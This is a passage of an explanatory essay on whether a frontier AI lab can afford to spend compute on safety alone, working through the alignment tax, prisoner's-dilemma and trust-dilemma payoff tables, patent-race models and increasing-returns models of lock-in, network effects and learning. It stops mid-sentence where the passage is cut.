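# Can one AI developer afford to invest in safety alone? What R&D race and increasing-returns models say

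## The safety tax and the basic parts of a race model

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models of its day. Its main input is compute, meaning chips, data centres and the electricity to run them. The same chips can train a stronger model, serve paying customers or support research on making models safe, so a lab that uses more compute for safety has less for the other two. People in the field call this loss a safety tax, or an alignment tax. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on an online forum, defines it as the extra cost, in money, developer time, compute and lost performance, of ensuring that an AI system is aligned (roughly, that it does what its developers intend), compared with an unaligned alternative.

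If every lab bore the same safety tax, none would fall behind. The hard case is unilateral restraint, where one lab slows down without any promise that its rivals will. Suppose three labs are equally advanced and each uses half of its compute to make models more capable. One lab then moves half of that compute into safety work, while the other two carry on as before. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates the delay from such a choice in an illustrative scenario. A lab at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that halves its research share, the fraction of its compute used for capability, takes 22.1 months.

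A four-month delay is small for a lab that gives up half its effort. If progress were proportional to research compute and the number of chips stayed fixed, the restrained lab would need 36 months. Gan assumes diminishing returns, so that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace, and this alone lowers the figure to about 25 months. The rest of the reduction comes from growth in compute. Each lab's compute doubles every six months whatever it does, so the slower lab reaches the later stages with more chips than its rivals had at those stages. This offsets much of the delay, but the lab still finishes after its rivals.

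Smaller shifts cause much shorter delays. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed three measures of progress inside labs, including compute allocation, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company estimated safety's share of its research and development compute at about 6 percent for one week in July 2026. Doubling that share at the expense of capability work would set a lab back less than two weeks on Gan's assumptions. Proposals to slow the whole industry involve much larger shifts. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which pacing cuts capability research from 66 to 20 percent of a lab's compute. A lab that made that cut alone would lose about seven months in Gan's scenario.

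### Forms of the tax

A lab can take extra compute for safety from capability research or from customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the two sources. If the lab takes chips from customers, it can provide fewer services, but new capabilities arrive on the same dates. Taking chips from research delays every later capability.

Safety work can also delay release. A lab can use very little compute on safety and still hold a finished model back for months of testing. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a blog post from the early days of ChatGPT, measures this delay as the time between having a trained model and having one aligned well enough to deploy. The delay was about nine months for OpenAI's GPT-3. Repeating the process later, with the data and code from the first attempt, took about three months.

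Safety work can also leave the lab with a weaker or costlier product. The post expresses weakness as a cost, the extra compute that the safer model needs at the time of use to match the less safe one. If a model must always answer twice so that the better answer can go to the customer, the tax is 100 percent. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. Those competitors were more widely adopted, though the products also differed in other ways.

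Finally, a lab can give up revenue by refusing to build or sell something. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a company that turns down a facial recognition system because it could undermine civil liberties.

A lab that stops once for three months and then matches its rivals' pace stays about three months behind, while a lab that always runs a tenth slower falls more than a month further behind each year. Even when the gap in months stays constant, the gap in capability can grow. In Gan's scenario, progress speeds up so much that the second half of the capability gain takes only the last three of the 18 months, so a lab following the same path three months late has made only half the gain when the leader finishes.

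However, recurring costs need not grow. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* considers AI systems that do the alignment work for the next generation of models. If that work would ordinarily take 1 percent of the new model's development cost, a 1,000 percent tax raises it to only 11 percent. The danger is a handicap that passes from one generation to the next, because then the taxes compound.

### Three tests of restraint

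Whether a lab can afford to invest in safety alone depends on what "afford" means. It could mean that the lab survives, with enough customers and investors to pay for its next model. It could mean that the lab stays at the frontier, with a model as good, or nearly as good, as any other. Or it could mean that the lab's restraint lowers total risk, which is the chance of a catastrophe from any lab's AI, including its rivals'.

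The lab that halved its research share probably survives, provided the market has room for a company in third place. But it loses its place in the race because it arrives four months after both rivals, and by Gan's formula its chance of becoming the commercial winner falls from 33 percent to about 27 percent. Its effect on total risk is also limited, because unless the rivals respond, they still arrive in month 18, with whatever danger their speed brings.

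A lab that publishes a useful safety technique and then goes bankrupt has still lowered total risk if its rivals adopt the technique, while a lab that stays ahead may raise total risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), acknowledges this tension in his own strategy. A leading company can do more to move others towards good practice, he writes, but "being ahead also accelerates the field".

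### From patent races to AI races

Economists have built mathematical models of contests like this since the 1970s. In a patent race, firms spend money on research, and the first to reach the invention gets the patent. Askell and colleagues, then all at OpenAI, helped bring this reasoning into the debate about AI. They started with companies that would prefer to be careful. Suppose each values first place above second and second above third. A company that cuts safety work to go faster improves its own expected rank and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut too. Askell and colleagues drew this "race to the bottom" from an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman.

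Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, and Askell and colleagues asked why they do not race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures. They also noted that the advantages of following sometimes outweigh those of going first, because followers can free-ride on a leader's research, learn from its customers and wait for the rules to settle. AI development may also be a perpetual race, in which a developer can defend a lead but never finally win. They offered their analysis for the more pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

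Later models share this outline but differ in their players and the choices those players have. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) has two states that either race or pause. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) has two firms that pick any speed from zero to a maximum and can change it at any moment. Gan's three labs each choose one research share for the whole period. A firm that can resume as soon as its rival pulls away risks less by pausing than a lab that cannot change its choice. States do not go bankrupt when they fall behind, so a model of states can help explain a lab's incentives but is little help in judging whether the lab would survive.

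A modeller must then set the size of the prize, which is the extra profit or power the winner gets beyond what the losers keep. In Gan's baseline, every lab that avoids a catastrophe keeps a business of a certain value, and the winner gets an additional three times that value. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no final prize. Each firm instead earns profits continuously, which rise with its own capability and fall by a smaller amount as its rival's capability rises.

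Both papers include a shared hazard, a risk of catastrophe that any developer's work creates and all developers face. This risk gives even a purely selfish firm a reason for caution, because its recklessness can destroy its own profits. The risk of an accident that harmed only the public would give a selfish firm no such reason unless courts, regulators or customers penalized the firm.

Fudenberg and Koh first assume that firms observe each other's progress exactly. If new capabilities are instead hidden until deployment, restraint becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that abandons it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

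### When racing is the best response

In a small example that combines these parts, two labs each keep a business worth 2, and one of them wins a prize worth 8. If both race or both hold back, each has an even chance of winning. A lab that races alone has a 7 in 8 chance. Each lab that races also creates an independent 10 percent chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing.

If both labs hold back, each expects 2 + 4 = 6. If only one races, it expects (2 + 7) × 0.9 = 8.1 and the other expects (2 + 1) × 0.9 = 2.7. If both race, each expects 6 × 0.81, or about 4.9. Lab A's payoff comes first in each cell.

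| 10 percent risk per racing lab | Lab B holds back | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A holds back** | 6, 6 | 2.7, 8.1 |
| **Lab A races** | 8.1, 2.7 | 4.9, 4.9 |

A player's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given the other player's choice. Racing is A's best response whether B holds back (8.1 against 6) or races (4.9 against 2.7), and the same is true for B. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which each is a best response to the other. The only one here is for both labs to race, although both would prefer the top left cell, where both hold back.

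This is a prisoner's dilemma. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) gives the general condition as an order of payoffs, from best to worst: racing against a restrained rival, mutual restraint, mutual racing, and restraint alone. Restraint alone can rank last without ruining the lab. Lab A gives up almost half of its expected payoff by holding back while B races, but it still has a business, and it has cut the chance of disaster from 19 percent to 10 percent. Whether it survives depends on how much the loser of the race keeps.

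Now raise the risk that each racing lab creates to 40 percent and leave everything else alone.

| 40 percent risk per racing lab | Lab B holds back | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A holds back** | 6, 6 | 1.8, 5.4 |
| **Lab A races** | 5.4, 1.8 | 2.2, 2.2 |

A's best response is to hold back if B does, but still to race if B races. The table now has two Nash equilibria and is a coordination game, which writers on AI often call a trust dilemma. A's choice depends on what it expects B to do. Askell and colleagues compare the expected value of each choice, weighting the payoffs by the probability that B holds back. By that rule, A should hold back if it thinks B is at least 37.5 percent likely to do so, whereas in the first table A should race whatever the probability.

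In this example, the labs face a prisoner's dilemma until the risk per racing lab reaches one third. Between one third and one half, they are in a coordination game, where each does best to do what the other does. Above one half, each does best to hold back even if the other races. These thresholds are lower if the losing lab keeps more. If each lab's business is worth 6 instead of 2 and the prize stays the same, the dilemma ends at 23 percent, and above 30 percent each lab does best to hold back whatever the other does.

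Roussel and colleagues find a similar sequence for states as the harm from a catastrophe rises relative to the value of winning. They also find an asymmetric case, in which the front-runner pauses and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to superintelligence is so dangerous that it is already a trust dilemma. That conclusion depends on the paper's estimate of the risk, and someone with a lower estimate can accept the same game theory and still expect a race.

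### Three answers

Many people inside the industry fear that a company that holds back will lose the race. The 1,171 lab employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) said each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, described the labs' position in the same terms as the first table. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers a theoretical reason: players undervalue the option to wait when they see coming second as a threat to their existence.

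Fudenberg and Koh think even firms that care only about profit can choose restraint. The two firms in their model race when the risk is low. When it is high, each holds back to protect its own future profits. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible.

Gan's results support a third position, that a lab can survive restraining itself but achieves little by doing so alone. Gan assumes that losing labs keep a business. When one lab slows sharply, its rivals slow only part of the way, so total risk falls much less than under a rule that binds every lab. Anthropic made a related argument in June 2026, saying that a pause by one lab would change who leads the field without bringing about the wider deliberation it thought necessary (Quartz, 2026).

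## The view that restraint loses the race: patent-race models and small leads

Whether a short safety delay can make a lab lose the race depends on how much the lab's earlier work still improves its chance of winning after the delay. In the first mathematical models of patent races, earlier work doesn't improve that chance at all, so a pause does little harm. In some later models, where progress accumulates, even the smallest lead makes the rival give up.

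### Races without memory

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, modeled several identical firms pursuing the same invention. Each firm invests once, at the start, and the amount determines its hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that it makes the discovery if no firm has done so yet. The first firm to succeed takes the whole prize. A firm's chance of winning is its hazard rate divided by the sum of all firms' hazard rates.

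The hazard rate stays constant until someone succeeds, so a firm that has searched for two years is no more likely to succeed next month than one that started this morning.

Suppose two labs each have a hazard rate of 5 percent a month, so each has an even chance of winning. If one stops for a month to work on safety, its rival has a 4.9 percent chance of finishing during that month. If the rival doesn't finish, the two labs again have even chances. The pause therefore lowers the first lab's overall chance of winning from 50 to 47.6 percent. Running a tenth slower for the whole race would lower it about as much, to 47.4 percent, and running at half speed would lower it to 33 percent.

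Loury's firms pay once and cannot change their minds. Lee and Wilde (1980), in a paper also titled *Market Structure And Innovation*, replaced most of the up-front cost with a running cost, which each firm pays until someone makes the discovery. The expected profits in the two models are:

- Loury: hV / (a + h + r) − x
- Lee and Wilde: (hV − x) / (a + h + r) − F

Here V is the value of the prize, h is the firm's hazard rate, a is the total hazard rate of its rivals and r is the interest rate. The firm's research spending, x, is a single payment in Loury's model and a rate of spending in Lee and Wilde's. F is a fixed cost of entering.

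This small change reverses how firms react to each other. In Loury's model, if one of several equal firms does less research, the others invest more, because their money now has a better chance of earning the prize. In Lee and Wilde's model, the others spend less, because they are under less pressure to finish quickly. An AI lab has both kinds of cost. Data centres it commits to years ahead resemble Loury's single payment, while compute it rents by the month resembles Lee and Wilde's running cost. So even these simple models leave it unclear whether a lab's restraint would make its rivals speed up or slow down.

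Both models imply that competition makes the discovery happen sooner. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) found in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* that competition can make research faster than is best for society, even when it carries no risk of catastrophe.

Reinganum objected that each firm in these models chooses its spending only once, when a real firm would adjust it as the race unfolds. Her own model allowed such adjustments but kept the constant hazard rate, so a firm's past research still did not affect its current chances.

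The assumption that a race has no memory fits AI development less well than it fits trial-and-error search, where it may be fair because each attempt is independent of earlier ones. A lab builds each model with code, data and experience from the previous one, so a lab that takes a month off still lacks that month's work when it returns.

### Ten steps to a prize

Suppose two labs compete for a prize of 100, which goes to the first to complete ten steps. Each step takes a month and costs 8. If the labs finish together, a coin toss decides the winner. A lab with no rival would spend 80 to win 100, making a profit of 20. If two labs are level and both race to the end, each spends 80 for an even chance at the prize and expects to lose 30 (50 − 80 = −30), so one of them must quit.

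Now lab A spends a month on safety while lab B takes a step. B has nine steps left and A has ten, and neither can go faster than one step a month, so B is certain to win if both carry on. A can win only if B gives up. But with one step left, B would pay 8 for a prize of 100 whatever A did. With two steps left, it would pay 16, knowing that it would also take the last one. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies at every earlier step, including the present one, where B has to spend 72 to win 100, so B will never quit. A can work this out too, so it quits at once to save its money, and loses the prize because it spent one month on safety.

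This can happen even when the prize is large enough to cover both labs' costs. Two labs that are level with six steps left could both afford to race to the end, since each would expect to net 50 − 48 = 2. But a lab that fell one step behind would still quit, because it would be certain to lose even if it kept spending.

Once A has quit, B can spend a month on safety work and lose very little. The prize arrives a month later, which lowers its value to B by less than 1 out of 100 at an interest rate of 10 percent a year. The loss from the same safety work therefore depends on when a lab does it, because a lab that takes a month while the two are level loses the prize.

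This gives a lab that cares about safety a reason to race first and be careful later. Its rivals can reason the same way, which makes the early part of the race more intense. The plan also depends on the defeated rival, A, staying out. If A could resume whenever B paused, B could be only as cautious as its lead allowed.

### What preemption requires

Economists use "preemption" to mean the leader's power to drive out a rival. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) asked when an arbitrarily small head start is enough to do this. They called such cases ε-preemption, after the mathematical symbol for a tiny quantity.

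They found that it does not require progress to be as predictable as in the ten-step race. In their first model, a firm's hazard rate rises with the time it has spent on research, but the follower might still get lucky and make the discovery first. Research loses money at the start, when the hazard rate is low, and becomes profitable later. The prize is large enough to make research worthwhile for one firm, but not for two if both race to the end.

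The firm that started earlier is the first to reach the point where continuing pays even against a rival that never quits. The follower has not reached that point by then, so it would expect to lose money by staying in and would quit. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower quits at the start, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's. A follower stays in the race only if it has some chance of becoming the more likely winner.

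The follower's prospects depend on whether it can leapfrog the leader, that is, overtake it in accumulated progress. In this model it cannot, because both firms gain experience at the same rate and the leader never stops. If the leader chose to pause, its lead would no longer be guaranteed.

Preemption also requires that firms cannot commit themselves in advance. If the follower could commit to continuing no matter what, the leader would instead face a certain loss and quit. A lab whose government or parent company will fund it whatever happens nearly has such a commitment. It could fall a month behind without giving up, and might even drive out a rival that was ahead.

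### How followers can leapfrog

Firms rarely know exactly what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and colleagues showed that this uncertainty can keep a follower in the race. In their model, each firm sees its rival's progress only at the end of each period. During the period, it can stand still, take one step at a low cost, or take two steps at more than twice that cost.

Suppose the leader has one step left and the follower has two. The prize is still 100 and a single step still costs 8, but a lab can now take two steps in a month for 20. If both labs finish in the same month, the one that has done more work in total wins, and a coin toss settles a tie.

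If the leader were sure that the follower would quit, it would take the cheap single step. But then the follower could sprint, draw level and have an even chance of winning 100, which is well worth the 20 it would spend. If the leader were certain to sprint, the follower would quit, and the leader would have sprinted unnecessarily. In equilibrium, therefore, both labs choose at random. The leader sprints 60 percent of the time, and the follower sprints 24 percent of the time and otherwise quits. The follower wins about one race in twenty, and its expected profit is zero.

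A follower that is two steps behind quits immediately, because even at top speed it cannot catch up before the leader finds out and responds. If firms learned of each other's progress twice as often, a follower would give up when it was more than half a step behind. As the information lag shrinks to zero, the longest delay a firm can recover from also shrinks to zero.

A larger prize lets a follower one step behind stay in the race at a greater distance from the finish and makes the leader sprint more often, but it does nothing for a follower two steps behind. A larger prize may also lengthen the information lag. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, found that very strong rewards for winning can discourage firms from disclosing interim breakthroughs. Such secrecy would make it harder for a leading lab to know that it was safe to slow down.

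A firm that is behind can also leapfrog its rival by luck. In another model by Fudenberg and colleagues, firms must make a preliminary invention before they can work on the final one. A firm that has done less research may still make the preliminary invention first, and its rival may then be so far behind that it quits.

If the chance of a breakthrough is constant within the first stage, a short pause during that stage does a lab little harm. Two labs that each have a 5 percent monthly chance of making the preliminary invention are in the same position as the labs without memory. A month off lowers a lab's chance of getting there first from 50 to 47.6 percent, even if the race is effectively over once one of them succeeds. A winner-takes-all race is therefore not enough to make a month of safety work ruinous. The lab must also be unable to win back the small lead it gives up.

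### Effort after a gap opens

A follower must decide whether to quit, and firms that stay in the race must decide how hard to work. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, studied two firms in a two-stage race with random discovery. The leader does more research than the follower, and both increase their efforts if the follower catches up. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, reached the same two conclusions in a race where only the gap between the competitors matters.

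The leader works harder because it is closer to the reward. Suppose a project has two stages, each with an even chance of success. Completing the first stage is worth 50, because it leads to an even chance of winning 100, while completing the second is worth the full 100. A firm in the second stage will therefore pay up to twice as much for the same improvement in its odds of completing its current stage.

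If AI labs behaved this way, a lab that fell behind through restraint would also have less reason to invest, so it would tend to fall further behind. This effect doesn't depend on the revenue that a leading lab can put back into research, which none of these models includes.

However, the total effort in the race depends on which lab holds back. If one of two level labs holds back and falls behind, the models predict that both will ease off, because competition is fiercest when rivals are close together. The restrained lab would probably lose. If a leader instead uses up its lead on safety and lets its rival draw level, the models predict that both will work harder, so an attempt to make AI development safer could bring about the most intense phase of the race.

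### When the follower works harder

Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, argued that these models do not match what many firms do. He gave the example of Celera Genomics, which challenged the publicly funded Human Genome Project in 1998. The public project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 and sharply increased its pace. Celera started as the underdog but, by Doraszelski's account, completed a draft first, in 2000.

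In his model a firm's hazard rate has two parts:

h = λu + γz^ψ

The firm's current effort is u, and z is the stock of knowledge it has built up through past effort. That stock loses a fixed share of its value each year as staff leave and know-how goes out of date. The weights on current effort and accumulated knowledge are λ and γ, respectively. If γ is zero, past effort does not count and the model reduces to a race without memory. The exponent ψ determines whether each additional unit of knowledge is worth less than, the same as, or more than the one before.

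When each unit of knowledge is worth the same, the follower always spends more than the leader. The leader can ease off because its existing knowledge keeps giving it a chance of success even while it does little new work. The follower lacks that advantage. Doraszelski had to solve the model by computer, and he found this pattern across hundreds of combinations of the other settings.

In one example, the leader starts with one and a half times the knowledge that firms eventually settle at, and the follower starts with none. The follower spends more than the leader throughout and narrows the gap. The follower wins 28 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent in a race without memory and zero under preemption.

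The result is less favourable to followers when each additional unit of knowledge is worth more than the last. The follower may then spend less than the leader until it has built up enough knowledge. The follower outspent the leader from every starting position in only 13 percent of the cases Doraszelski computed. Even so, the knowledge gap always shrank in 68 percent of all the cases, partly because the leader had more knowledge that could go out of date.

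The version of the model most favorable to followers may not fit AI labs. Doraszelski adds current effort to past knowledge, so a firm with enough knowledge can win without further effort. He pointed out that if knowledge helped only in combination with current effort, leaders would have more reason to keep working and the advantage could shift back to them. That case seems closer to frontier AI, where a lab must spend compute on training to turn its expertise into a new AI model.

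Doraszelski found that the empirical research was sparse but mostly supported the view that firms try to catch up when they fall behind. One study he cites found that makers of high-end computers did so when they fell behind the technological frontier. Another found that disk drive firms behind the leader were more likely to innovate. These studies make it hard to believe that firms generally quit when they fall slightly behind, although they do not show that the followers usually won.

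### Risky research paths

A follower can also change the kind of research it does. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* (1987) describes a two-stage race between firms with different potential for innovation. The leader invests more, and the follower is more likely to choose a riskier research path over a safer one that takes the same effort on average.

Suppose the leader will finish in 10 months. The follower can choose a reliable method that takes 12 months or an uncertain one that takes either 8 or 16, with equal probability. Both average 12 months, but the follower is certain to lose with the reliable method and wins half the time with the uncertain one.

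Risk here means uncertainty about when the research will succeed, not danger to the public. In AI, an uncertain method could also be dangerous if it were a new way of training models that nobody yet knew how to test or control.

The effect of one lab's restraint on its rivals then depends on their positions. If the leader spends three months on safety and finishes in month 13, the follower can win for certain with its reliable method, without gambling. If the leader spends only one month, it still finishes before the follower could with the reliable method, so gambling is still the follower's better option. If restraint causes a lab that was level with its rivals to fall behind, they have less reason to take chances, but the restrained lab is more tempted to. It might be careful with its current model and then gamble on a method it understands less well to catch up.

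Dasgupta and Stiglitz found that firms in a competitive market may take too few such risks, because society benefits from a wider search while each firm mainly wants to finish soon. Their conclusion applies to ordinary inventions, where a failed project harms only the firm that paid for it.

### How much second place is worth

In most of these models the loser gets nothing. *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?* (Thompson and Kuhn, 2017) examines what happens to firms that lose real patent races. A new US patent application normally stays secret for 18 months, so two firms can file for the same invention without knowing about each other. The patent examiner then rejects the later firm's overlapping claims and names the earlier patent. Thompson and Kuhn searched more than four million documents from patent examinations for these rejections.

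About a tenth of all patents were in such races. The share was almost 16 percent in computing and about 5 percent in biotechnology. Only 33 percent of the losers abandoned their applications, compared with about 12 percent of the winners. The other losers still received a patent, though a narrower one, because part of their work did not overlap with the winner's. In slides from 2019, Thompson and Kuhn described the theory as "winner takes all" and the practice as "winner takes more".

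To estimate what winning is worth, they compared firms that filed within six months of each other. They argued that an accident such as a lawyer's illness could decide who came first over so short a period, so the winners and losers should otherwise be similar. The winners did 14 percent more follow-on research, as measured by later patents that cited their own earlier ones. Winning had no detectable effect on a firm's total research spending or its profits.

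This evidence counts against the idea that a narrow defeat is usually ruinous, but the method can detect a race only if both firms file a patent application. If a small lead had made one firm quit early, as in the ten-step example, Thompson and Kuhn would not have seen the race. Their data show that many close races continue to the end, but can't show how many end early.

The firms are also a poor comparison for a frontier AI lab. Large companies take part in many patent races at once, and the biggest ones in the data won roughly half of theirs, so losing one made little difference to the company as a whole. A lab that depends on one line of models cannot spread its losses this way. The results for individual projects are more relevant to such a lab, and they show that losing harmed a project clearly but moderately.

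The value of second place can change the outcome of the ten-step race. Suppose the winner still gets 100 but the second lab to finish gets 50. A lab that is one step behind with seven steps left would have to spend 56 to earn 50, so it quits. With six steps left it would have to spend 48, so it carries on and finishes second. Second place would have to be worth more than 80 to keep a follower in the race from the start. A small lead therefore drives out a rival more easily early in an expensive project than near the end, when the rival has already paid most of the cost.

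Better rewards for the loser also reduce the pressure to race. In Doraszelski's model, both firms do less research as the loser's payoff rises. If the loser can copy the invention at once and earn as much as the winner, each firm prefers to let the other do the research.

The table compares these assumptions for a lab that starts level with one rival, except in the last row, where the rival has already quit. The permanent slowdown cuts the lab's speed by a tenth. Percentages are the lab's chance of winning if its rival does not change its effort.

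| Assumption | Effect of a one-month delay | Effect of a permanent slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Past effort does not count; each lab has a 5 percent monthly chance of success | Falls from 50 to 47.6 percent | Falls from 50 to 47.4 percent |
| Progress accumulates in visible monthly steps, the follower cannot catch up and the loser gets nothing | The lab quits and loses the prize | The lab quits as soon as it is clear that it will finish second |
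| As above, but rivals see each other's progress a month late and can sprint | About 5 percent if the rival has one step left; expected profit is zero | The lab quits once it is two steps behind |
| A random breakthrough decides the race, with a constant 5 percent monthly chance for each lab | Falls from 50 to 47.6 percent | Falls from 50 to 47.4 percent |
| Past knowledge keeps producing results without new effort, and each unit is worth the same | The lab outspends its rival and recovers part of the lost ground | The lab's knowledge and its odds settle at a lower level, but it stays in the race |
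| Second place pays more than the remaining cost | The lab finishes second and keeps a business | The lab finishes second, and later |
| The rival has already quit for good | The prize arrives a month later | The prize arrives about a month later in a ten-month race |

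## The view that losses compound: increasing returns, learning and network effects

A patent race ends when someone makes the discovery, but AI labs sell one model while they build the next. A lab that loses customers during a safety delay may therefore have less money, data or experience to put into its next model, and it could keep falling behind even after the delay ends.

A market has increasing returns when being ahead makes it easier for a firm to get further ahead. Such a market may tip, meaning that one firm ends up with all or nearly all of the customers. Whether it tips depends on where the leader's advantage comes from.

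### Adoption and lock-in

Many technologies improve as people use them, because their makers learn from experience. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed that this can let small accidents lock a market into one technology, even if another would have served people better.

An earlier version of the model appears in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983). Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but every adopter makes a technology more valuable to later buyers. Someone who naturally prefers A will choose B if

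n_B − n_A > (a − b) / r

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of people who have already adopted A and B. The buyer would value A at a and B at b if nobody had adopted either, and each adopter of a technology adds r to its value.

Until one technology's lead reaches this threshold, buyers follow their own preferences and the lead moves up and down at random. Beyond the threshold, both kinds of buyer choose the leader, and nobody buys the other technology again.

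Suppose the threshold is a lead of ten adopters for both kinds of buyer. If A and B are level, each has an even chance of taking the market. If A is two adopters behind, perhaps because its maker held back a release for testing, its chance falls to 40 percent. It falls to 20 percent at six behind and to zero at ten. A small delay in this model does limited harm unless the market is already close to the threshold, whereas in the ten-step race a lab that fell one step behind quit at once.

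Lock-in happens only if each new adopter makes a technology more attractive. Hydroelectric power becomes less attractive as it spreads, because the best dam sites are used first. Buyers then turn to whichever technology has fewer adopters, and the two share the market. A lab with more customers than its chips can serve may also become less attractive as it grows, since it has to limit use or raise prices. Two technologies can also share a market if the gains from further use level off.

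Arthur uses the car engine as one example. Petrol seems to have gained its decisive edge over steam in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than steam cars. Large manufacturers then switched to petrol, which made the lead permanent.

Buyers in this model must choose immediately and keep what they choose, whereas a company that pays for AI by the month can switch when a better AI system appears. Also, no one in the model owns a technology or sets its price, so a supplier that has fallen behind cannot win buyers back with a discount.

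Search engines show that a better product can overturn a lead. Yahoo led the market in the 1990s, when it sorted websites into categories by hand. In 2001 Google started using records of what people clicked on, and by 2003 it was the market leader (Prüfer and Schottmüller, 2021, *Competing with Big Data*). The Santa Fe Institute's profile *W. Brian Arthur* mentions Google's success against Yahoo and AltaVista as an example of lock-in, even though Yahoo had the early lead.

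### Networks and expectations

A telephone is more useful when more people have one. Economists call this a network effect. It can also work indirectly, as when a popular computer attracts more software. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, studied firms that sell such products.

Customers in their model first form expectations about how many people will use each product. The firms then decide how much to sell, and in equilibrium the expectations turn out to be right. Katz and Shapiro found that one firm can have the whole market to itself only if

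v(A) ≥ A

A is the most any customer would pay for a product nobody else used, and v(A) is the extra value each customer gets from a network of A users. Production costs nothing, and each price cut of 1 brings in one more customer.

If A is 100 and a network of 100 users is worth 100 to each of them, a firm that everyone expects to dominate sells 100 units at a price of 100. A rival that nobody expects to have any users has to give its product away. If a network of 100 users is worth only 60 to each of them, the dominant firm sells fewer than 100 units, and even a rival with no network can sell some at a profit.

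Network effects never make tipping certain in this model. Even where one firm could take the whole market, there is always another equilibrium in which all firms have equal shares, and customers' expectations determine which one occurs. The harm from a safety delay would therefore depend on how customers interpreted it. If they thought the lab was dropping out of the race, they would leave and make that belief come true, but if they regarded such delays as routine, the lab might lose very little.

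Compatibility removes the danger because customers who can use the firms' products together all belong to one network, and equal shares are then the only equilibrium. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility, while those with small ones favour it. A smaller firm can sometimes make its product compatible without the larger firm's help by building an adapter. In the 1960s, for example, Honeywell wrote a program that let its computers run software made for IBM's. A lab that had fallen behind through restraint could likewise make its models work with tools written for a rival's.

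An AI model does not become much more useful to one person when a neighbour uses it too. The indirect effect is more plausible, since software developers may build tools mainly for the most popular model. But Katz and Shapiro assume that each customer buys only one brand, whereas a company can use one lab's model for programming and another's for customer service, and developers can support several models. A lab that falls a few months behind may therefore lose only some of a customer's work.

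### Practice and falling costs

Firms also learn by producing. As a manufacturer makes more units, its workers and engineers find cheaper ways to make the next one. An AI lab can learn to run its models on fewer chips. *Learning-by-Doing, Market Structure and Industrial and Trade Policies* (Dasgupta and Stiglitz, 1988) found that such learning leads to monopoly under some conditions and allows competition to persist under others.

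Much depends on whether the follower keeps selling while it learns. Suppose a unit costs 10 to make at first, and a firm's unit cost falls by 1 for every ten units it has made, down to a floor of 5. The leader has made 40 units and the follower 20, so their unit costs are 6 and 8. If the leader keeps selling twice as much as the follower, it will have made 100 units by the time the follower has made 50. The gap in experience will have grown from 20 units to 50, but both firms will have a unit cost of 5.

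Prüfer and Schottmüller point out that permanent tipping cannot occur in standard learning models as long as the follower sells something in every period. It can occur if customers' tastes are so similar that a large enough cost advantage leaves the follower with no sales. It can also occur if the follower runs out of money before it catches up, which is a serious danger for a lab that must pay for data centres in the meantime.

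The leader may still become more dominant for a time. In *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing*, Cabral and Riordan (1994) modelled two firms that set prices and sell to a series of buyers with different tastes. They defined dominance as increasing when the leader is more likely than the follower to make the next sale. In a stronger form, the leader's chance also rises as its lead grows. They proved that both forms hold if firms care very little or a great deal about future profits, and constructed other cases in which neither does.

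Being ahead in such a market is worth less than it seems, because firms that foresee the advantage cut their prices to win it. If two equal firms know that the next sale will bring an extra 10 in later profits, each is willing to cut its price by 10 to get the sale. The customer then receives the whole advantage. Cabral and Riordan found that when the leader's chance of a sale rises with its lead, learning is "privately disadvantageous", meaning that it benefits society but leaves the firms worse off.

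A restrained lab that stays out of a price war for the lead therefore also avoids the cost. That helps the lab less if its rival has a clear advantage and was never going to pay the full price, because such a rival has to offer customers only slightly more than the lab can, and it keeps the rest.

### Learning from customer data

Customers can also improve a product by leaving data on what they wanted and whether they got it. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, modelled two firms that learn in this way. Customers choose only on quality and price, so one firm wins all of them in each period. The data it gains help it win the next period too, so the same firm wins every time, though it need not be the one that starts with more data.

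An entrant beats an incumbent if its product, leaving data aside, is better by at least a threshold that Hagiu and Wright call Δ:

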